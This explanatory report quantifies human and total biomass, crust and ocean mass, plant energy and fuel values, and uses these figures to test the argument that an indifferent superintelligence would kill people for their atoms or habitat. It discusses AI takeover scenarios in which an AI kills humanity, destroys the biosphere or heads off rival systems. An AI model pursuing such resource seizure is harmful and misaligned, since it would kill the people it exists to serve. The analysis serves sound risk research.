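# How much of Earth's matter, land and energy humans and other living things hold

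## The question and the quantities that answer it

Living things hold a small part of Earth's matter, cover much of its land, and run on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches it. Humanity's weight, food supply and industrial economy can be measured in kilograms, square metres and watts. Ecologists collect such figures to find out how far people dominate the planet's ecosystems, a question that Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014) posed in a review of land use. The figures are also relevant to an argument about artificial intelligence.

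The argument concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, that is indifferent to human survival and takes whatever serves its goals. Its best-known form is a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, usually cited to his chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). His colleague Soares (2023) repeats the line in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that such an AI neither hates people nor loves them, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An earlier version of the idea appears in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a mailing-list message in which Brown (1999) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that everyone could die if a superintelligence were better off with people's atoms, "however slightly".

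Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Soares's post by asking for a numerical estimate of how much more an AI would have if it killed everyone. He guessed very little, and thought mass death was more likely to come from a ruined habitat than from an AI harvesting people's bodies.

### Bodies and habitat

The line about atoms contains two claims. The first is that human bodies are valuable to an AI as material or fuel. The second is that an AI would find a use for the land, air, water, temperature range and food supply that keep people alive (habitat, for short). A reader can accept either claim and reject the other, and settling each one requires different quantities.

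MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, groups air, sunlight, water, food "and even the human body" together as matter or energy that an AI could put to other purposes. But the body is by far the smallest item on that list, and an AI that took only the others would kill people just as surely. In Soares's extreme case, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere, would leave Earth to freeze even if the AI took nothing from human bodies.

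Habitat can also be destroyed without being useful to anyone. MIRI describes machinery that copies itself exponentially and gives off so much waste and heat that Earth becomes uninhabitable within months. The relevant quantity in that case is how much heat the planet can shed, not how much energy a forest contains. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt adds that people could survive the loss of their habitat, since AIs with a slight wish to keep them alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but house the survivors in a shelter.

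MIRI names one more motive, which is that people left alive could build a rival superintelligence. Quantities of matter and energy don't measure this motive, and it could be decisive even if human bodies and land were worthless.

### Stocks, flows and shares

A stock is an amount present at one time, such as the carbon in a forest. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the carbon that the forest adds in a year. Likewise, energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which energy moves, measured in watts, or joules per second. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) puts a person's food intake at 8.4 million joules a day. Dividing that by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 97 watts, which most authors round to 100.

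People who argue about the biosphere as fuel easily confuse the energy stored in living things with the energy plants add each year. Schramski and colleagues estimate that all living matter holds 19 zettajoules of chemical energy (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules) and that plant growth adds 2 zettajoules a year. That growth maintains the stock and would take nine or ten years to replace it. An agent that burned everything would get 19 zettajoules once, while one that lived off the growth would get at most 2 zettajoules every year, so which approach yields more energy depends on how long the agent plans to continue.

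Mass needs similar care because biologists measure it in three ways, which Haberl and colleagues list as fresh weight, dry matter and carbon content. A cubic metre of wood contains on average about 250 kg of carbon, according to a bioenergy report by Germany's national academy of sciences (Leopoldina, 2012). Carbon makes up roughly half of dry plant matter, so the dry wood weighs about 500 kg. When fresh, the same wood may weigh a tonne, the rest being water. Comparing the fresh weight of one organism with the carbon content of another can therefore produce an error of a factor of four. Global comparisons usually use carbon, because water content varies widely between organisms and water is no use as fuel. They are given in gigatonnes of carbon (Gt C), or billions of tonnes.

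Many global estimates are accurate only to within a factor of about two. Still, when two quantities differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), no plausible correction to either will change which is larger. For example, all human bodies together contain about 0.06 Gt of carbon, nearly four orders of magnitude less than the 550 Gt that Schramski and colleagues give for all living things.

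Rough figures also catch errors. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky takes from a chatbot the fraction of the Sun's output that falls on Earth, and then checks it by hand. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. The disc's area over the sphere's area is

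(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth, as the chatbot had answered.

A fraction like this one depends on the denominator chosen. BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units*, an entry in a Harvard database of biological quantities, puts the growth of the world's plants and algae at 0.21 watts per square metre of the planet. That is 0.13% of the 160 watts of sunlight that reach an average square metre of the surface, or 0.06% of the average of about 340 watts per square metre above the atmosphere.

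Published percentages can be miscalculated, and they can mislead if the reader overlooks what they are a percentage of. *HANPP* (Lant, 2021), an encyclopedia article on how much plant growth people take, puts the yearly growth of land plants at 18.6 × 10²⁰ joules and calls this 0.15% of the 37,693 × 10²⁰ joules of sunlight reaching Earth, but the division gives 0.05%. The printed percentage would need about a third as much sunlight, which is close to what land alone receives, so it may have been calculated from that amount. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* puts human use of sunlight, most of it through crops, at about 11% of the energy that goes into wild photosynthesis. That is a sizeable share, but crops use only a tiny fraction of all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

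### Two conversions

Energy statistics usually come in exajoules (10¹⁸ joules) a year, while physicists give sunlight in terawatts (10¹² watts). A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so one terawatt sustained for a year delivers about 31.6 exajoules. Schramski and colleagues put world energy consumption in 2013 at 0.53 zettajoules, or 530 exajoules, which works out to 16.8 terawatts (530 ÷ 31.6).

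Human energy use can mean either total energy supply or final energy. Total energy supply covers all fuel and primary electricity entering the economy, before conversion losses. Final energy is what customers buy after those losses, as petrol, heat or electricity. Leopoldina puts total supply at 500 exajoules a year worldwide and final energy at 350, or 15.8 and 11.1 terawatts, so using final energy gives an answer 30% lower.

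The other conversion turns carbon in living matter into joules. Leopoldina gives 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon (a megajoule is a million joules). The cubic metre of wood, with its 250 kg of carbon, then holds 9,250 megajoules, as much as a human body running at 100 watts uses in nearly three years. A gigatonne of carbon holds 37 exajoules, and an agent that burned it over a year would get about 1.2 terawatts.

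Other sources give anything from 33 to 40 megajoules, and the spread has causes that are easy to trace. Lant's value, 32.8, is the heat of burning pure carbon. Another article in the same online Encyclopedia gives that number for carbon and 142.1 megajoules for a kilogram of hydrogen. Living matter contains hydrogen, which adds heat. It also contains oxygen, which takes some away, because atoms already bound to oxygen have in a sense partly burned. A formula named after Boie, which the International Flame Research Foundation (IFRF) reproduces in its guidance on fuels, allows for both:

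heat (MJ per kg of dry fuel) ≈ 35.2 C + 116.2 H − 11.1 O

C, H and O are fractions of the dry mass, and the full version has small terms for nitrogen and sulphur. IFRF reports that the formula agrees well with measurements on 62 types of biomass. Dry wood is 45–50% carbon, 6–6.5% hydrogen and 38–42% oxygen, according to 5Eures' *Wood properties as a fuel*. For wood with 50% carbon, 6% hydrogen and 42% oxygen, the formula gives 17.6 + 7.0 − 4.7, or 19.9 megajoules per kilogram. *Comparison of Energy Values*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives 19.8. Half of this wood is carbon, so that is about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

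Other figures are lower partly because they use the net heating value instead of the gross. Burning hydrogen produces water vapour, and the gross value includes the heat released when that vapour condenses, while the net value excludes it. A kilogram of dry wood produces roughly half a kilogram of water. Excluding the heat from its condensation removes about 1.3 megajoules per kilogram of wood, which lowers the figure to about 37 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

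The energy in a kilogram of living carbon also depends on what the living matter is made of. The BioNumbers entry on plant growth treats all of it as carbohydrate and gives 39.9 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. A second entry, *Average energy stored per carbon fixed in photosynthetic organisms*, gives 39, from a textbook on aquatic photosynthesis. Fat has more hydrogen and little oxygen and comes to around 50, so well-fed animals carry more energy per kilogram of carbon than trees do. Schramski and colleagues use a round 35. For living matter as a whole, nearly all of it plants, 37 is a fair working value. The published averages all lie within about 12% of it, and many of the mass estimates are less certain than that.

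### When a resource is worth taking

The presence of energy or matter in a thing does not make the thing worth collecting. Schramski and colleagues leave most of the world's buried carbon out of their count of recoverable fuel, on the ground that the deposits are too dispersed or too hard to reach to return more energy than they cost. Soares accepts a test of this kind for the biosphere: does it hold more energy than an AI would spend getting at it? In symbols there is not much to it:

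net yield = what the resource gives − what it costs to collect and process

For living matter the second term can be large. Leopoldina found that the fossil energy used to farm and process biofuels often cancels most of the energy they deliver. eXtension's *How much heat does biofuel have* explains that the water in a fuel must also heat up and boil off before the fuel can burn, and that this heat is lost unless the equipment condenses the vapour again. Heating and boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2.6 megajoules, so the half-tonne of water in a fresh log uses up around 1.3 of the log's 9.25 gigajoules, which is a tolerable loss. In material that was nearly 90% water, boiling off the water would use up all the energy. These energy requirements are for present-day equipment. An advanced AI could surely lower them, but it would still have to gather the material and separate the water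 from it.

To be worth collecting, a human body or a hectare of forest must have a positive net yield, and that yield must also compare well with what the same machines could get in the same time from the next best source. In a passage that the economist Caplan quotes, Yudkowsky describes leaving a person alive as an opportunity cost, the economist's term for what the best alternative use would have brought. Collecting people has an opportunity cost too, because the machines doing it are not laying solar panels or digging ore.

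Soares objects that an AI need not choose between the biosphere and the Sun when it can harvest both. He is right about an agent that can keep building machines until every worthwhile job has some assigned to it. For such an agent, the comparison determines only the order of work, because it would eventually harvest every source with a positive net yield. An agent short of machines or time may never harvest a poor source. But a small yield doesn't protect anyone by itself. Yudkowsky argues in his essay on sunlight that an agent with no interest in Earth has no reason to give up even half a billionth of the energy it could collect for Earth's sake. The core of Christiano's reply was that when the yield is so small, even a weak reason to spare Earth would be enough to outweigh it.

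The same test applies to matter and land, but in different units. For matter, the yield is kilograms of some wanted element, and the effort of extracting it depends heavily on how concentrated it is. For land, the yield is whatever the agent could build or collect there. Where habitat would be lost as a by-product, the quantity to calculate is how much output the agent would give up by keeping Earth cool and clean enough for people.

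The report first compares the mass of human bodies with that of other life, then the mass of all living matter with that of rock, sea, air and human-made things. It next covers land, plant growth and power use, followed by the energy that living things would give as fuel and the heat that Earth can shed. It puts a price on bodies and habitat last because that requires all of these quantities.

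## Weighing human bodies and all other life

All human bodies contain between 0.06 and 0.1 Gt of carbon, and all living things contain about 550 Gt. The human figure comes from a simple multiplication. The figure for all life draws on hundreds of studies, some with estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Most of that difference concerns microbes deep underground, and it changes the comparison less than one might expect.

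### The carbon in human bodies

Most published comparisons go back to *The biomass distribution on Earth*, by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), a census of every kingdom of life. Its calculation for humans needs four numbers, which the Milo Lab, co-author Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, set out in code published alongside the census. They are the UN's population estimate for 2015 (about 7.4 billion), an average body mass of 50 kg, a water content of 70%, and a carbon content of 50% in the dry matter that remains:

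7.4 × 10⁹ × 50 kg × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁰ kg

All human bodies together contain 0.056 Gt of carbon, which rounds to 0.06. The average person in this calculation consists of 35 kg of water and 15 kg of dry matter, including 7.5 kg of carbon.

The average of 50 kg includes children, which is why it seems low. Walpole, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2012) provide a useful check in *The weight of nations*, where they estimated the mass of the world's adults in a different way. For each country, age group and sex, they multiplied the number of people by average body mass, which they calculated from surveys of height and body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Their total was 287 million tonnes for 4.63 billion adults in 2005, or 62 kg each. Regional averages ranged from 57.7 kg in Asia to 80.7 kg in North America.

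In 2005 the world had about 6.5 billion people, including nearly 1.9 billion children aged up to 14. For the whole population to average 50 kg, those children would have had to average about 20 kg, roughly the weight of a six-year-old. That is plausible, if slightly low for the age group. Children now make up a smaller share of the population, and adults have grown heavier, so today's average is probably a few kilograms above 50. It can't be much higher, because Walpole and colleagues calculated that the total mass of adults would rise by only 20% if every country had the body mass index of the United States. Applying the adult average of 62 kg to everyone, including children, is a worse mistake than using 50 kg, since it overstates human mass by about a quarter.

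Population growth has moved the figure a little. With today's 8.3 billion people and the same assumptions, the result is 0.062 Gt. The carbon fraction matters more, because several values are in use:

| Carbon as a share of body mass | Carbon in a 50 kg person | All people in 2015 (7.4 billion) | All people in 2026 (8.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5 kg | 0.056 Gt | 0.062 Gt |
| 16.7% (one sixth) | 8.3 kg | 0.062 Gt | 0.069 Gt |
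| 18% | 9 kg | 0.067 Gt | 0.075 Gt |
| 23% | 11.5 kg | 0.085 Gt | 0.095 Gt |

The two lower values are round conversions that biologists apply to animals in general. The two higher ones come from tables of the human body's chemical elements, and the 23% figure is for a standard 70 kg man whose body contains 16 kg of carbon. Adults are closer to 60% water than 70%, and they carry fat, which is about three-quarters carbon. Children and lean people contain more water, so the worldwide average is probably below 23%. About 0.075 Gt is a reasonable middle value for today, though nearly everyone quotes 0.06 Gt.

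BioNumbers' *Estimates of the biosphere's human biomass* records a still lower estimate of 40 million tonnes of carbon, or 0.04 Gt, from a 2003 book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. Part of the gap is due to population growth, as there were then about 6.3 billion people. The rest comes from Smil's lower figure of a little over 6 kg of carbon per person.

### How the census of life works

Two earlier attempts at a complete account exist. Smil made one, as a subsection of a book for general readers. The ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens made the other in the early 1970s, left out bacteria and fungi, and described their own study as "intended for early obsolescence". Bar-On and colleagues had satellite maps, DNA surveys and much wider sampling to work with. Their results were as follows:

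| Group | Carbon (Gt) | Uncertainty factor | Implied range (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 | 4–36 |
| Archaea (single-celled, resembling bacteria) | 7 | 13 | 0.5–90 |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and others) | 4 | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals, including 0.06 of humans | 2 | 5 | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01–4 |
| All life | 550 | 1.7 | 320–940 |

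Dividing and multiplying the best estimate by the uncertainty factor gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Bar-On and colleagues preferred factors to the usual plus-or-minus because independent estimates of the same group often differ severalfold. For the same reason, they usually averaged estimates with the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n estimates), which keeps one very large estimate from dominating the average.

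For plants, they used a figure from a team led by Karl-Heinz Erb, a co-author of the land-use review by Haberl and colleagues. Erb's team made seven maps of the carbon in the world's vegetation and averaged them. Two are based on forest inventories, in which countries report their forest area and the amount of wood per hectare. Four are based on satellite measurements of features such as tree height, which fieldworkers have matched to the mass of trees on sample plots. The seventh assigns a standard carbon density to each type of vegetation.

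None of these sources covers everything. Satellite maps of tropical forest omit roots and grass, so Erb's team added them. In the inventory maps, they assumed that savannas and other thinly wooded land hold half as much carbon per hectare as forests in the same country. That assumption is the main weakness, because the maps could all share the same error about savannas. The spread of the seven maps implies that their average is accurate to about 10%, but Bar-On and colleagues used a wider uncertainty of 20% to allow for a shared error. This is about how far the highest and lowest maps lie from the best estimate. Erb's maps also leave out mangroves (about 4 Gt), and mosses and similar ground cover add perhaps 5 Gt more. Published estimates for seaweed range from 0.0075 to 2.55 Gt, but even the highest is very small compared with 450 Gt.

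For microbes there is nothing like a forest inventory. Researchers count cells in samples, then scale up:

carbon = cells per cubic metre × cubic metres of habitat × carbon per cell

The open ocean is the best-measured case. Three research teams had gathered cell counts at different depths, and multiplying the counts by the volume of water at each depth gives totals of 1.7 × 10²⁹, 1.3 × 10²⁹ and 0.8 × 10²⁹ cells. The geometric mean is 1.2 × 10²⁹. A typical marine cell contains 11 femtograms of carbon (a femtogram is 10⁻¹⁵ grams), so the total is

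1.2 × 10²⁹ × 11 × 10⁻¹⁵ g ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ g

or 1.3 Gt. Bar-On and colleagues then raised this to 1.6 Gt because some cells live on drifting particles. Those cells make up only about 7% of the total, but each contains around three times as much carbon as a free-floating one. They judge the result good to within a factor of 1.8.

### The trouble with deep microbes

Nearly all the uncertainty about bacteria comes from places that few people have sampled. About 60 of the 70 Gt in the census is in rock and groundwater deep beneath the continents. The formula is the same as for the ocean, but boreholes are scarce, and many of the cells cling to rock instead of floating in the water. Estimates based on groundwater counts therefore need a multiplier to include the attached cells. Bar-On and colleagues name the ratio of attached to floating cells as a major source of their uncertainty.

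Estimates of this kind have been badly wrong before. In 1998, the microbiologist William Whitman and colleagues estimated that microbes in sediment under the sea floor held about 300 Gt of carbon, two-thirds as much as all the world's plants. Their samples didn't represent the ocean's less productive regions. When Jens Kallmeyer and colleagues included those regions in 2012, the estimated number of cells fell tenfold. The estimate of their carbon fell about a hundredfold in total.

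The continental figure may also be coming down. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* reports a reassessment by Magnabosco and colleagues, also from 2018, that puts all bacteria and archaea at 23 to 31 Gt of carbon, compared with about 78 Gt in the census. A later paper from Milo's own group, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), gives these microbes a mass of about 200 Gt, including water. At the 15% carbon used for humans, that would contain about 30 Gt of carbon, in line with the reassessment.

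Replacing 78 Gt with a figure between 23 and 31 Gt lowers the total for all life from 550 Gt to about 500 Gt.

### How firm the human share is

With the census's own numbers, the human share of living carbon is

0.06 ÷ 550 ≈ 0.00011

or 0.011%. Caltech Magazine's *Earth in the Balance* expresses it as one nine-thousandth. Put the other way round, it would take about 70 trillion people to equal the mass of all life, according to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*. An agent that gathered up every living thing for its carbon would get all but a hundredth of one percent of it from something other than people.

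The human share is still useful despite a tenfold uncertainty in the mass of bacteria, because plants make up four-fifths of the total and their mass is known to within about 20%. If the mass of bacteria were a tenth of the census figure, the total would drop by 63 Gt, to a little under 490 Gt, and the human share would rise from 0.011% to 0.012%. If it were ten times the census figure, the total would reach almost 1,200 Gt and the human share would fall to 0.005%, about half the usual figure, though recent revisions make this case less likely. Bar-On and colleagues also tested whether plants outweigh bacteria by drawing random values from the range of each, and plants were heavier in about 90% of the draws.

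The human side adds an error of its own, chiefly from the carbon fraction. Today's population contains 0.062 to 0.095 Gt, which is a factor of 1.24 either side of a middle value of 0.077. If the errors in the two figures are independent, their factors combine through the squares of their logarithms:

ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.7)² + (ln 1.24)²) ≈ 0.57

The combined factor is e^0.57, or about 1.8. The share is then 0.014%, with a range of 0.008% to 0.025%. Treating the spread of carbon fractions as a statistical range is a judgement, but another choice would barely change the result, because most of the combined factor comes from the 1.7. "About 0.01%" is a fair summary, though with today's population the true value is more likely above 0.01% than below it.

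*The sizes of life* (2023), a later analysis that sorts the world's biomass by organism size, reports much wider errors, roughly two orders of magnitude for organisms up to about 10 grams and one order for larger ones. These errors apply to the biomass within each size class and don't carry over directly to the total, because they partly reflect uncertainty about how big the organisms are. A different size estimate can move carbon from one class to another without changing the total.

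### Livestock, wild mammals and crops

Humans weigh about as much, in carbon, as the world's termites or the single species Antarctic krill, each of which comes to around 0.05 Gt. Fish contain 0.7 Gt, and arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) more than 1 Gt, most of it in the sea. Among mammals the picture is completely different. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, give these figures in fresh weight, which converts to carbon on dividing by six:

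| Mammals | Fresh mass (million tonnes) | Carbon (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 420 | 70 |
| Other domesticated mammals | 210 | 35 |
| Humans | 390 | 65 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 39 | 6.5 |
| Wild mammals on land | 22 | 3.7 |

The figures for humans and livestock are close to those of the 2018 census. Both are based on government headcounts multiplied by average weights. Domestic pigs alone weigh about 40 million tonnes, nearly twice as much as all wild land mammals, and dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes. Wild land mammals amount to only 3 kg per person.

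Wild animals are much harder to count. Greenspoon and colleagues found worldwide population estimates for 392 land species, about 6% of the total, and multiplied them by average body masses to get 12 million tonnes. For another 4,413 species, they used a statistical model, trained on the 392, to predict population density from body mass, diet, range, conservation status and taxonomic group. Those species added 10 million tonnes. The 95% range is 13 to 38 million tonnes for the headline land figure and 20 to 80 million for the marine figure.

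The result matches the 2018 census for land mammals, which works out at about 20 million tonnes of fresh weight. This agreement supports the result less than it seems to, because the Milo Lab calculated the 2018 figure as the geometric mean of three estimates, one of which was under 6 million tonnes.

The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues objected to the 2023 method. They preferred to multiply locally measured population densities by the size of each species' range, which produced 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al.*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 10 large species made up about 85% of that mass, and that the numbers for them were absurdly high. Eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1, and there would be ten times as many blue wildebeest as wildlife experts count. Fieldworkers tend to study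 animals where they are plentiful, so applying local densities to a whole range overestimates the population. The reply is convincing on these large species, which have been closely monitored for decades, but less decisive for small mammals, because nobody has good worldwide counts of most bats and rodents.

The comparison with humans changes little whichever estimate is right. Even 55 million tonnes of wild land mammals would contain about 9 million tonnes of carbon, a seventh of the amount in people and under 0.002% of the carbon in all life.

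Poultry also contain more carbon than wild birds, about 0.005 Gt compared with about 0.002 Gt, but these estimates have a wider margin of error. The wild bird figure is a compromise between two methods that gave 5 million and 24 million tonnes of fresh weight, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

Crops are by far the largest mass of living things that humans manage. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that they contain about 10 Gt of carbon, which is 2% of the carbon in all plants and around 60 times the carbon in people and livestock together. The estimate comes from maps by Erb's team, who treated a full year's growth of crops without woody stems as the amount standing in a field. The 10 Gt is therefore in effect a year's growth. The average amount present is lower, because a wheat field holds about a year's growth just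 before harvest and next to nothing for part of the year.

### How much life people have removed

The biggest human effect on the mass of living things is the loss of trees. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that plant biomass, and with it the total for all life, is about half of what it was before civilisation. They rely on a worldwide tree count, which includes an estimate of how many trees there used to be, and on a comparison by Erb's team between existing vegetation and what the same land could carry if nobody used it.

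Bar-On told Caltech Magazine that the main causes of the loss were probably forest management and the conversion of wild land to pasture. A forest that people keep cutting holds less carbon than one left to grow old, even when its area stays the same. If plants once held about 900 Gt of carbon and now hold 450, the loss comes to 54 tonnes for every person alive, or about 6,000 times the 9 kg of carbon in a person's body. People removed this living matter mostly to use the land or the wood, rather than to obtain its atoms.

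The potential-vegetation method estimates the mass of forests that don't exist, so its results can't be checked by measurement. Encyclopedia of the Environment notes that the shortfall of about one half depends on the assumptions behind the reconstruction. Applying densities from older studies of undisturbed vegetation to today's map also overstates how much carbon is present, because much of the land is no longer undisturbed.

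The record for mammals since 1850 is fairly good. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises a study in which Greenspoon and others reconstructed the mass of every mammal group from that year onward. The mass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million. Most of the loss was at sea, where industrial hunting in the mid-20th century helped cut the mass of marine mammals from 130 million tonnes to 40 million. The combined mass of humans and domesticated mammals grew to about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals' share of total mammal mass fell from around half in 1850 to about 5% in 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

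The early figures are rough. Subtracting 130 from 200 leaves 70 million tonnes of wild land mammals in 1850, while Our World in Data takes 50 million from the same study and warns that the wild figures are highly uncertain. The institute also reports that human mass grew by roughly 700%, which would be an eightfold increase. Population grew only about sixfold, so the average person would have to weigh around 30% more than in 1850. Better-fed adults and a smaller share of children could explain some of that, but "700%" in the release may also mean sevenfold.

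Estimates of mammal mass in the distant past conflict. Bar-On and colleagues calculate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before humans spread, from 0.04 to 0.17 Gt of carbon, because livestock and people have more than replaced the wild animals lost. Their starting point for land mammals comes from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues for a much higher starting point, about 700 million tonnes of wild herbivores at the end of the last ice age. Its table lists Barnosky's estimate as 200 million tonnes and another, by Smith and colleagues, as 800 million. If the 700 million figure is right, the carbon in mammals has risen by only about a third. Neither starting point is reliable, because fossils and modern game reserves are only indirect evidence for herds that vanished more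 than 10,000 years ago. This uncertainty does not affect estimates of how much mammals weigh now.

### Mistakes with units and denominators

The most common error is to compare the fresh weight of people with the carbon in everything else. Humans weigh 0.39 Gt fresh, and dividing that by the 550 Gt of carbon in all life gives 0.07%, more than six times too high. The error is easy to miss because both numbers are in gigatonnes. Using the same measure for both gives a sensible answer. Humans contain about 0.12 Gt of dry matter and all life about 1,100 Gt, so the human share is 0.011%, the same as for carbon. The share by fresh weight is nearly 0.02%, assuming that living matter as a whole weighs four times its carbon, as fresh wood does. This difference is real, since people contain proportionally more water than trees.

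The other frequent error is to quote the human share of mammals as though it were a share of life. The same bodies can be more than a third of the total or a ten-thousandth of it:

| Human bodies as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 36% |
| All animals | 2.5% |
| Living matter other than wood and deep microbes | 0.03% |
| All living matter | 0.01% |

Humans' share of animal mass is much less certain than their share of the mass of all life. The estimate of total animal mass has a fivefold uncertainty because few people have sampled soil insects or deep-sea fish well, so the human share could be anywhere from 0.6% to around 15%.

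The third row excludes plant stems and trunks, as well as deep microbes, because they are relatively inactive. Stems and trunks make up about 70% of plant mass and are mostly wood, while deep microbes may take thousands of years to replace themselves. Without them, living matter totals about 180 Gt, of which 150 Gt is leaves and roots and the rest is fungi, surface bacteria, protists and animals. This total is the better denominator for measuring how much of the planet's active tissue is human, but an agent that wants carbon or fuel would count all the wood.

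Rounded percentages cause smaller errors. Our World in Data says humans outweigh wild mammals by more than seven to one, the result of dividing 36% by 5%. The masses themselves, 390 and 61 million tonnes, give a ratio of 6.4. Its appendix also lists 987 billion dogs worldwide. At the assumed 22 kg each, they would weigh over 20 billion tonnes, about twenty times as much as all mammals combined. The figure should plainly be 987 million, which gives the roughly 20 million tonnes that Greenspoon and colleagues report.

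## Comparing living matter with rock, sea, air and human-made things

All human bodies together have about one 66-billionth of the mass of Earth's crust, and all living things together have about one 12-millionth. Both fractions are fairly reliable, but they are a poor guide to what an agent looking for building material would mine, because it would want particular elements, and bodies and rock contain very different ones.

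### Shares of the planet's mass

The figures here are fresh weights, which include water. At the average of 50 kg used earlier, 8.3 billion people weigh 4.15 × 10¹¹ kg.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that all living things together weigh 1.1 trillion tonnes dry and 2.2 trillion tonnes fresh. They multiplied the mass of carbon by 2.25 to get the dry weight, then doubled that to get the fresh weight, because they had found that fresh weight is about 1.9 times dry weight for tree stems, 2.1 times for roots and 3 times for leaves. Their dry total matches the one from the 2018 census partly by coincidence, since they started from less carbon, about 500 Gt, and used a larger conversion factor.

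Geologists calculate the mass of the crust from its area, thickness and density. *A reference Earth model for the heat producing elements* (Huang, Chubakov and colleagues, 2013) combined three maps of the crust's thickness, based on seismic surveys, satellite measurements of gravity and the speed of seismic waves that travel along the surface. The maps put the average thickness of continental crust at 35.7, 32.7 and 34.8 km. The resulting mass for the whole crust is 2.73 × 10²² kg, give or take 18%, and three-quarters of it is continental.

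A second model provides a check on the continental part. *Geo-neutrinos and the Radioactive Power of the Earth* (2011) describes continental crust as covering 40.5% of the planet's 5.10 × 10¹⁴ square metres, with an average thickness of 34.3 km and a density of 2,900 kg per cubic metre:

0.405 × 5.10 × 10¹⁴ × 34,300 × 2,900 ≈ 2.05 × 10²² kg

Huang and colleagues estimate 2.06 × 10²² kg. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because crust models tend to share much of their seismic data, but an error large enough to affect the comparison is very unlikely.

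| | Mass (kg) | Human bodies as a share | All life as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ocean | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Crust | 2.7 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Whole Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If the Earth's crust were divided equally, each person would get about 3.3 billion tonnes of rock. Most of that rock is deeper than any mine, so it may be fairer to compare living matter with a thinner layer. The ecosphere is the shell of air, water and soil, about a kilometre thick, in which life exists. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, estimate its mass at around 10²¹ kg. All life makes up about two parts in a million of that mass, and human bodies make up less than one part in a billion.

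### What bodies and rocks are made of

A material's ore grade is the fraction of it made up of the wanted element. A miner must process one divided by the grade in kilograms of material to get each kilogram of the element. Halloy and colleagues point out that getting a kilogram of copper from ore containing 1% copper requires digging, crushing and processing 100 kg of rock. The miner must also supply the energy to break the element's chemical bonds, which for most metals in rock are bonds to oxygen.

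Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, compared bodies and crust in this way when he studied a hypothetical disaster he called global ecophagy, in which microscopic self-copying robots consume the biosphere. The body and crust percentages below come from his paper, Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, except those for iron, which are common textbook values. The last column gives an ordinary material that is a better ore than either bodies or crust.

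| Element | Share of the human body | Share of the crust | Amount in all human bodies (tonnes) | A richer source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 61.1% | 46.6% | 250 million | Water, 89% |
| Carbon | 22.9% | 0.032% | 95 million | Coal, 60–90% |
| Nitrogen | 1.3% | 0.0046% | 5.4 million | Air, 76% |
| Phosphorus | 0.71% | 0.118% | 2.9 million | Phosphate rock, about 13% |
| Silicon | 0.026% | 27.7% | 110,000 | Quartz sand, 47% |
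| Iron | 0.006% | 5% | 25,000 | Iron ore, about 60% |
| Aluminium | 0.00001% | 8.1% | 40 | Bauxite, about 25% |

Every element in the table has an ordinary source richer than the body. For oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, that source is also among the most abundant materials on Earth's surface.

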